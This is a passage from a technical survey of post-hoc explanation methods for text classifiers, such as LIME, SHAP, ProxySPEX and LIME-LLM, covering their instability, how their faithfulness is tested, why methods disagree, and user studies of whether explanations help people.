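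Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before, are good at learning functions with this structure. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and converts them into a sum of terms. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. The sum predicted the model's outputs roughly 15–25% better than a sparse linear model, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

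The invented model would be hard for ProxySPEX because the model has a term for the pair "never" and "fails" but none for either word alone. A tree that splits on the most informative single word would gain nothing from splitting on either. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do worse when interactions lack the nested structure. In real sentences the effects probably cancel less completely, which would leave some single-word effects for the trees to split on first.

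SPEX and ProxySPEX both mask about half of the input on average, so they describe the model in a very wide neighbourhood. They also still need many model runs. In the ProxySPEX experiments, explaining a 256-word review took at least 4,000. A list of interactions is also harder to read than a list of words, a limitation noted in both papers. These methods may be worth the effort for someone who wants to know why a model misread one sentence, but they are less practical for explaining thousands of routine predictions.

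### Weights that depend on settings and chance

Changing the kernel width can even change whether a word seems to count for or against a prediction. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, with the same text and classifier, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

This can happen in the invented model if "never" and "fails" each lower the score by 0.35 on their own instead of 0.3. In the 16-word review, "never" then gets a weight of −0.05 if all perturbations count equally, 0.04 at the default width and 0.15 at a width of 0.1. All three weights are calculated correctly. They differ because the word raises the score in some of the surrounding texts and lowers it in others, and the width determines which texts count most. If a word's weight changes sign across a few widths, the word probably interacts with others, and reporting a single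 number for it would be misleading.

LIME's explanation of the same message can also vary by chance. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup messages, with simple classifiers that were over 90% accurate. For one message, LIME selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For messages from another pair of newsgroups, the selected words differed from run to run.

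Zhang and colleagues also object that many of the chosen words were uninformative, but the classifier may have relied on those words. In the example by LIME's creators, "Host" and "NNTP" looked just as arbitrary, and the classifier did rely on them. Knab and colleagues point out that when an explanation changes, people may not be able to tell whether the method or the model is responsible. Running LIME again on the same input and model helps to separate the two, because any difference must then come from LIME's sampling.

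Longer texts need more perturbations. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes using LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default 5,000 perturbations, the explanations changed from run to run. Repeatable explanations took about 50,000 perturbations, which raised the computing time from a few seconds to a few minutes per report. The instability isn't surprising, because if a report has 500 distinct words, 5,000 perturbations amount to only ten for each weight LIME has to estimate.

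Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found another source of instability in the way LIME combines random deletions with closeness weights. They studied images, using a version of LIME that keeps or hides each patch with equal probability. In an image with 20 patches, only about two perturbations in 100,000 hide at most one patch. At a kernel width of 0.25, a perturbation that hides ten patches gets a weight of about 10^−70, and one that hides a single patch still gets only 10^−7. Nearly all the perturbations therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty, which normally hardly matters, pushes the explanation towards zero. In one example with 16,384 perturbations, the important patches from two runs overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

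Their solution is to draw useful perturbations in the first place. Instead of sampling widely and then discounting most of the results, one version of GLIME keeps each patch with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and counts all the perturbations equally. Here σ is the kernel width. If σ is 0.5, the probability is 98%, and about a quarter of the perturbations of a 20-patch image hide exactly one patch. Tan and colleagues prove that this version approaches the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer samples.

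LIME for text is less exposed to this problem because of how it picks the number of words to delete. For a 16-word text, one in 16 perturbations lacks exactly one word, and these perturbations keep almost their full weight at the default width. The problem returns if someone chooses a much narrower width to make the explanation more local. For example, Mardaoui and Garreau's results were more spread out at a width of 0.05.

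Other proposals are harder to transfer to text. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds slight noise to an input, searches for the smallest further change that reverses the model's answer, and then searches for the smallest change that restores it. It fits the surrogate to the resulting pairs, which lie on either side of the boundary between the two answers. ABLE imitated the model better than LIME, GLIME and two other variants in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and network, but all six datasets were tables of facts, such as a borrower's details. The method relies on small numerical changes, which can't be made to a word itself but could be made to its embedding.

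*Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular anyway. For a short text, the simplest remedy is to use more perturbations and check that a second run gives nearly the same weights. But stability is only a minimum requirement. With enough perturbations, LIME would give "never" in the invented model a weight of 0.09 every time, and the explanation would still not show the double negative.

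### Sentences that nobody would write

When LIME deletes words, it can leave fragments such as "movie bad", which have the problems described earlier for broken text. GLIME and most other stabilised variants delete words the same way, so they have the same problems.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, fill the gaps with fluent words instead. Their method chooses which words to keep, and a language model fills in the rest, aiming to preserve the classifier's answer in half of the new texts and reverse it in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on these texts, much as LIME does, but uses only 20 texts per explanation, compared with LIME's 5,000. Texts get more weight in the fit if they share words with the original and have a similar meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings.

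An earlier method, LLiMe, uses a language model to generate unconstrained paraphrases. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so it is unclear which change affected the classifier.

They compared the methods on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), 50 hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and 50 ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). In each text, annotations marked the words that justify its label. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the words agreed with the annotations, measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random rankings score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

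| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on every dataset. It even beats Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internals to add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

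However, LIME's own scores are suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues attribute its CoLA result to broken sentences that "provide no signal", but with no signal LIME would score about 0.5. It scored 0.255, which means it ranked unmarked words above marked ones about three times out of four, a strong signal in the wrong direction. Reversing LIME's rankings would give about 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. One possible cause is that the weights referred to the opposite label, since a word that counts for "ungrammatical" counts against "grammatical".

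The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but LIME's software for text uses 25. If the experiment ran that software with a width of 0.75, a 16-word sentence missing one word would have had a closeness weight of about 0.0001 instead of 0.99, and the ridge penalty would have dominated the fit. Until someone resolves these questions, the reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are weak evidence that broken text was the problem.

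Even if LIME's scores were correct, the comparison would measure agreement with human annotators, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Choosing only texts that the classifier labelled correctly doesn't solve this, because a shortcut often leads to the right label.

The design of LIME-LLM may also favour agreement with people. When trying to reverse an answer, it preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, which could give them more weight than the classifier's behaviour justifies. The origin of some annotations is also unclear. According to the main text, two people labelled the film reviews and ungrammatical sentences independently, but an appendix describes them as checking labels drafted by an earlier version of Claude. Claude also filled the gaps in the main experiment. On film reviews, the score was 0.681 with Claude, 0.578 with GPT-4.1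 and 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash.

As with any replacement, the weights also depend on which words fill the gaps. The surrogate is still linear, so it can't show interactions between words. With only 20 texts, it may not even separate the effects of individual words, because a sentence with 20 distinct words gives it at least 20 weights to estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on the penalty and on the choice of words to mask.

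Testing classifiers on natural sentences is still reasonable, and it is fast enough for occasional use. LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation, while LLiMe took more than four minutes. We still need a test of whether the explanations predict the classifier's behaviour on new fluent sentences, using versions of LIME and LIME-LLM that both work as intended.

### Rules and Shapley values

Anchors, a well-known alternative to LIME that its creators developed later, also explains single predictions from a model's outputs. It looks for a short rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer, even when the rest of the text changes. For "This is not bad", the rule might be that the model answers "positive" whenever "not" and "bad" are both present. This shows that the two words affect the answer together, which LIME's separate weights for them don't show. But the rule doesn't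 show how much each word contributes, and a prediction that depends on many weak cues may have no short rule.

SHAP gives each word a number, as LIME does, but bases it on Shapley values from game theory. If we add the words of a text to an empty text one at a time, in random order, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when we add that word. The values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one.

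This makes SHAP better than LIME at handling redundancy. If either "wonderful" or "masterpiece" is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, whichever is added first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas LIME gave them only about 0.35 each in a 16-word review. SHAP does no better than LIME with "never fails". In the invented model, "never" lowers the score by 0.3 if it is added before "fails" and raises it by 0.3 if it is added after, which averages to 0. "Fails" also gets 0 and "impress" gets 0.3, the same values as in the linear fit that counts all versions equally.

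Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words, so for longer texts SHAP has to estimate them. Tan and colleagues show that one common version, KernelSHAP, solves the same regression as LIME without the ridge penalty and with different weights. A perturbation that keeps k of d words gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. In a 16-word text, a perturbation that lacks one word has a weight of 0.0625, and so does one that contains only a single word. A perturbation with eight words has a weight of about 0.00002. Nearly empty texts therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, so SHAP isn't local in LIME's sense, and it relies heavily on the model's response to fragments.

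SHAP's values may also poorly predict what a model will do when many words are missing. Butler and colleagues report that in the earlier SPEX experiments, SHAP often predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs less well than a constant would have, giving an R² below zero. This doesn't make the values wrong, because SHAP is meant to divide up the credit for one output, but it does make adding them up an unreliable way to predict the effect of deleting several words. LIME and SHAP alone also aren't enough to check a model whose developer has something to hide, because researchers have shown that a biased model can be built so that its LIME and SHAP explanations both look harmless.

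## How can one test whether an explanation is true to the model?

LIME's software reports a measure of fit, R², which it computes from the same altered texts as the explanation. Researchers need separate evidence to test whether an explanation is true to the model, or whether one method's explanations are better than another's. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | What researchers do | Example |
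|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Observe real users on the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Observe people, often laypeople, on a simplified task | People see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Calculate a proxy measure without people | Count the words in each explanation |

Only the first level directly tests whether explanations serve their purpose, but it is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as the baseline for these tests. Simplified tasks cost less and let researchers control conditions such as time pressure. Proxy measures are the cheapest, but they are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the proxy matters. For example, someone who reports that a method gives shorter explanations is assuming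 that shorter ones are easier to use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that an evaluation should match the claim it tests. Researchers who claim that their explanations help doctors need to test those explanations with doctors. Faithfulness is a claim about the model, and better diagnoses wouldn't establish it, because a false explanation can accompany a correct prediction. Most tests of faithfulness are therefore proxy measures.

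Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a shared table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. With enough cells filled, statistical analysis could show which tasks need similar explanations. For instance, preventing errors at a hospital bedside and moderating social media posts might need similar explanations because both involve quick decisions about single cases. Nobody seems to have built this table. It would be expensive, as they expected, because every cell requires a study in a real application.

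### Models with a known answer

The most direct proxy test uses a model simple enough for researchers to know which words it relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained linear classifiers (logistic regressions) and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME then explained 400 test predictions per dataset, using up to ten words for each. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both model types and both datasets. A simpler method that removes one influential word at a time did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often doesn't affect a tree's prediction.

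This is good evidence that LIME works on such models, but the measure is lenient. If a tree used four words and LIME listed them along with six irrelevant ones, LIME would still score 100%. The measure also ignores the size and sign of the weights. None of the models was a deep network, and all of them used bags of words, so broken sentences could not affect them.

A second experiment included a random forest of 1,000 trees that used averaged word embeddings, a model nobody could read. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, then checked whether explanations could identify such predictions. LIME did this better than three alternatives for all four kinds of model. The correct answers came from rerunning the model on altered inputs, which is also possible with a deep network.

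### Deleting the words that matter

If an explanation names the words behind a prediction, deleting them should make the model less confident, and keeping only them should leave its confidence almost unchanged. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the set of words in the explanation, and f is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the full text. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

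Suppose a classifier relies mostly on ratings and gives a review containing "amazing", "entertaining" and "9/10" a 0.96 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights the two adjectives and another highlights the rating. With invented probabilities for the altered texts, the measures are:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "amazing", "entertaining" | 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 | 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 |
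| "9/10" | 0.96 − 0.56 = 0.40 | 0.96 − 0.93 = 0.03 |

The rating is the better explanation on both measures.

The measures can also conflict. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "9/10", and either is enough for the model to give a probability of 1. An explanation that lists only "wonderful" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the model gives the same probability from that word alone. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because the probability stays at 1 when "wonderful" is removed and the rating remains. Only an explanation that lists both does well on both measures.

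An explanation that highlights more words has an advantage, so researchers compare explanations of equal length. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) measures sufficiency by keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and comprehensiveness by removing the same shares, then averages the results for each measure.

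Deleting words leaves broken text, which is a problem for these tests, as it is for LIME. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its training data. A model hasn't learned anything about kinds of text that were missing from its training, so its response to them depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting parameters. The usual objection is that confidence might fall because the text is strange and not because words are missing. Hase and colleagues consider this too weak, since for a particular trained model the change in the text undoubtedly caused the fall.

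They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder, and sees how the output changes. But the placeholder never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it happens to give the placeholder 0.90, the importance of "awful" is 0.05. Another training run might produce a model that treats every real word the same way but gives the placeholder 0.30, which would make the importance 0.65.

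One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts too, by adding a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed and the same label. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but the models coped much better with deletions, and it helped much more than choosing a better placeholder. However, it requires retraining, so it can't be used to check an explanation of a model already in use. The retrained model may also rely on different words from the original.

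Hase and colleagues also compared methods for finding the words that score best on the two measures, giving each method the same amount of computation. LIME, Anchors and Integrated Gradients didn't consistently beat a random search for sets of words. Only a more systematic search did, and it improved on the second-best method by up to 17 percentage points in comprehensiveness. This reflects poorly on LIME, but the winning method was designed to search for high scores on these measures, so its success shows that it is good at finding words whose deletion changes the output. Whether those words are a faithful explanation depends on how much one trusts the model's response to deleted text.

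Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests suit large language models. Such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but in "never fails" the effect of each word depends on the other. They also assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, which is doubtful if removing a comma can change its answer. The answer can even vary between runs on the same text, so a single comparison before and after a deletion may mostly measure chance. Repeating the runs can fix this last problem, but not the other two.

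### Agreement with people

Another common test compares the highlighted words with words that people marked as evidence. The *ERASER* benchmark contains seven datasets with such annotations, including film reviews, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and claims to verify. For explanations that select whole passages, one measure counts a match if the selected passage and a human-marked passage share more than half of the text they cover together.

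DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with human annotations measures plausibility and doesn't establish what the model relied on. In the example above, annotators would probably mark "amazing" and "entertaining", so the unfaithful explanation would score higher than the faithful one. LIME-LLM's high scores against human annotations have the same weakness.

Agreement with human annotations is an imperfect measure even of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people may explain the same decision differently, especially in subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech, so relying on a single set of annotations can penalise explanations that other people would accept. Judgements of plausibility also depend on expertise, since a layperson may be convinced by medical terminology that a doctor would recognise as nonsense.

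Annotations are more useful once other tests have shown that an explanation is faithful. A mismatch between the explanation and the annotations can then reveal that the model is using a shortcut, such as relying on ratings.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose testing whether a model's predictions can be reconstructed from explanations of them. This should be possible if the explanations describe how the model uses its features. The test involves neither people nor deletion.

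Their method works on tables of data. For a column such as income, they collect the contributions that SHAP or LIME assigned to it for many people and average them within ranges of income, which gives a curve of contribution against income. They do this for every column. To predict the model's output for a new person, they read one value from each curve and add these values to a constant. They don't adjust the curves to fit the model, so a second learning algorithm can't make up for flaws in the explanations.

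On 13 real datasets, predictions rebuilt from SHAP reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 54% for LIME. Much of LIME's deficit came from its ridge penalty, which had made the weights too small. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to fit, the figures were 82% for SHAP and 76% for LIME.

Unlike the count of recovered words, the test also detects wrong signs on the weights. While developing the test, Selbæk and Hammer found that in regression mode LIME's software stores its weights under one label and a copy with reversed signs under another. Reading the wrong copy made the rebuilt predictions worse than always predicting the average.

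They then tested the metrics by damaging explanations. They either added random noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values, so that the contribution of a high income might be assigned to a low one. A faithfulness metric should rank the intact explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each metric did so. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | What it measures | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
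|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether contributions match the effect of replacing several features with their averages | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Whether the explanations reproduce the model's outputs on new data | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Whether contributions match the effect of small random changes | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
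| Sparseness | How concentrated the contributions are on a few features | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the contributions are spread (less is better) | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Infidelity usually ranked the shuffled explanation above the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because infidelity depends mainly on the size of the contributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity usually favoured every kind of damaged explanation, because noise tends to inflate a few contributions, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Neither of these two metrics is meant to measure faithfulness, but a reader who sees them listed alongside faithfulness metrics may assume a better score means a better explanation.

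A metric can pass this test without measuring faithfulness. Max-sensitivity did well because noise makes explanations erratic, but a method that gave every input the same explanation would score perfectly for stability. The test also damaged the curves, which may favour the metric that uses them to rebuild predictions. Even so, that metric did no better than faithfulness correlation, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that it did.

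Their method doesn't transfer easily to deep text models. One can draw a curve over a range of incomes, but a word has no such range, and its contribution depends on the sentence. Adding up curves also can't reproduce interactions. The idea of checking a metric with damaged explanations transfers more easily. Before relying on a metric for text, researchers could shuffle the weights among the words of each review and see whether the scores fall.

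### Why methods disagree

Without an accepted test, people often compare several methods and hope that they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of them, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. The data scientists worried about differences in the top features, their order and their signs, but largely ignored differences in the numbers, which vary in scale between methods.

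Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to an LSTM that sorted news texts by topic. They compared each pair of methods on the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the words were in the same position on both lists. This is a strict test, because two lists of the same 11 words in random order would agree on only one position on average, or 9%. But the methods often chose different words as well. Even two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words.

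In a further study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

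Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why such conflicts arise. They prove that eight popular methods fit a linear surrogate near one input, as LIME does. The methods differ in how they define "near" and measure the fit.

| Method | Changes on which it imitates the model |
|---|---|
| LIME | Random deletions, with more weight on texts that have lost fewer words |
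| KernelSHAP | Random deletions, with most weight on nearly complete and nearly empty texts |
| Occlusion | Removal of one feature at a time |
| Gradient | Extremely small changes to the input's numbers |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Random noise added to the input's numbers |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the whole input between zero and its actual value |
| Gradient × Input | Scaling the whole input down very slightly |

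Two of these methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. In the invented "never fails" model, for example, the weight of "never" ranged from 0 to 0.30, depending on which deletions counted.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Each kind of explanation has a smallest achievable worst-case error over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation of that kind is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. For the "never fails" model, every linear explanation has a worst error of at least 0.15. The weights that fitted single deletions perfectly are off by 0.6 when both "never" and "fails" are missing.

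The theorem sets no limit when the model is of the same kind as the explanation, because the smallest worst-case error is then zero. For example, a linear explanation of a linear model can be right everywhere. In other cases, the theorem rules out a method that is best for every neighbourhood, but an explanation can still be accurate in the neighbourhood someone cares about. Users therefore have to decide which changes to the input interest them.

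In one experiment, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the output changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set the features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added a little noise. A deletion test on text therefore favours methods based on deletion. None of the eight methods is designed to show what happens when one word is replaced with another.

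Some disagreement comes from the models, not from the methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose "masterpiece" and "superb" nearly always occur together. One training run may produce a classifier that relies more on "masterpiece", and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies more on "superb". A faithful ranking has to differ between the two classifiers, a stable one has to stay the same, and a complete one can't leave the two words tied. One can avoid this conflict by accepting ties, or by explaining a single classifier without expecting the ranking to hold after retraining.

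### When attributions do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result about methods that are complete and linear, two properties often considered advantages. They call a method complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

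Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives one applicant a score of 0.5, and its average score on the baseline data is 0.3. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. This doesn't show that earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score. The attribution would still be +0.2 if the score fell as income rose around the applicant's income, as long as the applicant's score and the baseline average stayed the same.

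The proof extends this to models with many features. An attribution depends partly on what the model does far from the applicant, so for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether changing it slightly would have any effect.

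The theorem assumes that the features take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes a kind of model flexible enough to behave one way near the input and differently elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. "No better than guessing" refers to the worst case over all such models, so real models might be easier to explain.

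Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods did about as well as guessing on the images. The experiments didn't include text, and they used a version of LIME that adds noise to numbers instead of deleting words.

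The theorem also doesn't directly cover SHAP as people usually apply it to text, because each word then has only two values, present or deleted. SHAP can still lead to one of the same false conclusions. In the "never fails" model, "never" has a Shapley value of zero, although deleting it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5.

If the model is linear, the usual methods identify its behaviour correctly. A gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, because that is what it measures. More generally, explanations become informative if one can rule out models that bend too sharply. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, knowing its output and gradient at one point doesn't restrict its output at any other point. The same explanation does narrow down the possibilities if there is a known limit on how steep the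 model can be and how quickly its slope can change. A useful limit is hard to find for a deep text model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing any of ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Some questions about text need far fewer runs. For example, running a classifier on a few hundred reviews with altered ratings would show whether it relies on ratings.

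## Do explanations help people understand or judge a model?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning, and people have to understand the model better as a result. Tests of faithfulness cover only the first requirement. To study the second, researchers have to give explanations to people, and the results depend heavily on the tasks they set.

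### Recognising a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, ran three such experiments, with encouraging results. Two of them used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. The classifier, a support vector machine that used single words as inputs, labelled 94.0% of the test messages correctly, but it relied on incidental features of the collection, such as the names of frequent posters. The header word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

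To test how well the classifier would work elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. They trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Results on the test messages would favor the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations of six messages side by side, with at most six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would work better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and a simpler explanation method, each with messages chosen at random or by submodular pick, and recruited 100 workers for each combination. Most workers chose the cleaned classifier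 in every case, and they did so most often with LIME and submodular pick.

Other workers improved the original classifier by removing words that seemed irrelevant. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words for removal, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then removed words from each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more did the same for each of those, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. A chain of three workers took about 11 minutes altogether and removed about 200 words with submodular pick. This worked because words like "Posting" obviously have nothing to do with religion. The workers would probably have kept a misleading word that sounded religious.

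In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

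| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds just because they had more time or because the repeated questions made them suspicious. However, Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing the data's problems, so explanations seem to help people more than examples alone do.

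All three experiments involved severe faults that the researchers already knew about, and in the husky experiment they had created the fault themselves. The workers who compared two classifiers knew that one was better. None of the text models was deep. These experiments show that ordinary people can recognise a severe fault when an explanation points to it, but they don't show whether people would notice a subtle one in a model like BERT.

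### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this with two tests that they adapted from Doshi-Velez and Kim. The first, forward simulation, has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's answers for 16 or 32 new inputs.
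3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's answers for the inputs in step 2 again.

In the second test, counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, its correct label and the model's answer. They then predict the model's answer for an altered version of the input. They do this once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original answer.

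Hase and Bansal designed the tests so that people couldn't do well without understanding the model. Participants saw explanations only for inputs they weren't tested on, because a LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, which they had to predict. The researchers first measured each person's accuracy without explanations, to see what the explanations added. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants who always gave the correct label would score only 50%. Participants also had to answer every question, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases would have an advantage.

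The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tried to predict the answers of an LSTM that judged sentences from film reviews and another neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the answers about reviews and 70.7% of those about income. The table combines the two kinds of test and shows how many percentage points the students gained with explanations, with 95% margins of error.

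| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| A similar training example (Prototype) | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Edits that reverse the answer | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| All four together | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME's result on the census data is statistically significant. If LIME had no effect, a change that large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = .014). For LIME on film reviews, p is .834. Hase and Bansal also combined the datasets and analysed the two kinds of test separately. They found one more significant result, a gain of 9.53 points for Prototype in counterfactual simulation. Two of the 20 comparisons are therefore significant, but about one would be by chance even if no explanation helped. LIME's result on the census data therefore needs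 confirmation too.

The experiment was also too small to show that LIME helps less with text. Given the margin of error, its effect on film reviews could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. LIME's two results differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13.

There are still reasons to expect text to be harder. Census records always have the same columns. A student who learns from 16 examples how the network treats age can apply that to the next person, but a new review shares few words with the previous 16. Students also couldn't look back at the examples while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

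LIME's weights estimate the effect of deleting words, so they can also mislead readers about the effect of replacing them. One counterfactual question changed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network had labelled positive, to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it labelled negative. Some of the replacements made no sense. LIME's explanation had a constant of 0.91 and gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, so a reader would expect the label to stay positive whatever happened to those words. Only 7 of 13 students answered correctly after seeing explanations from the various methods.

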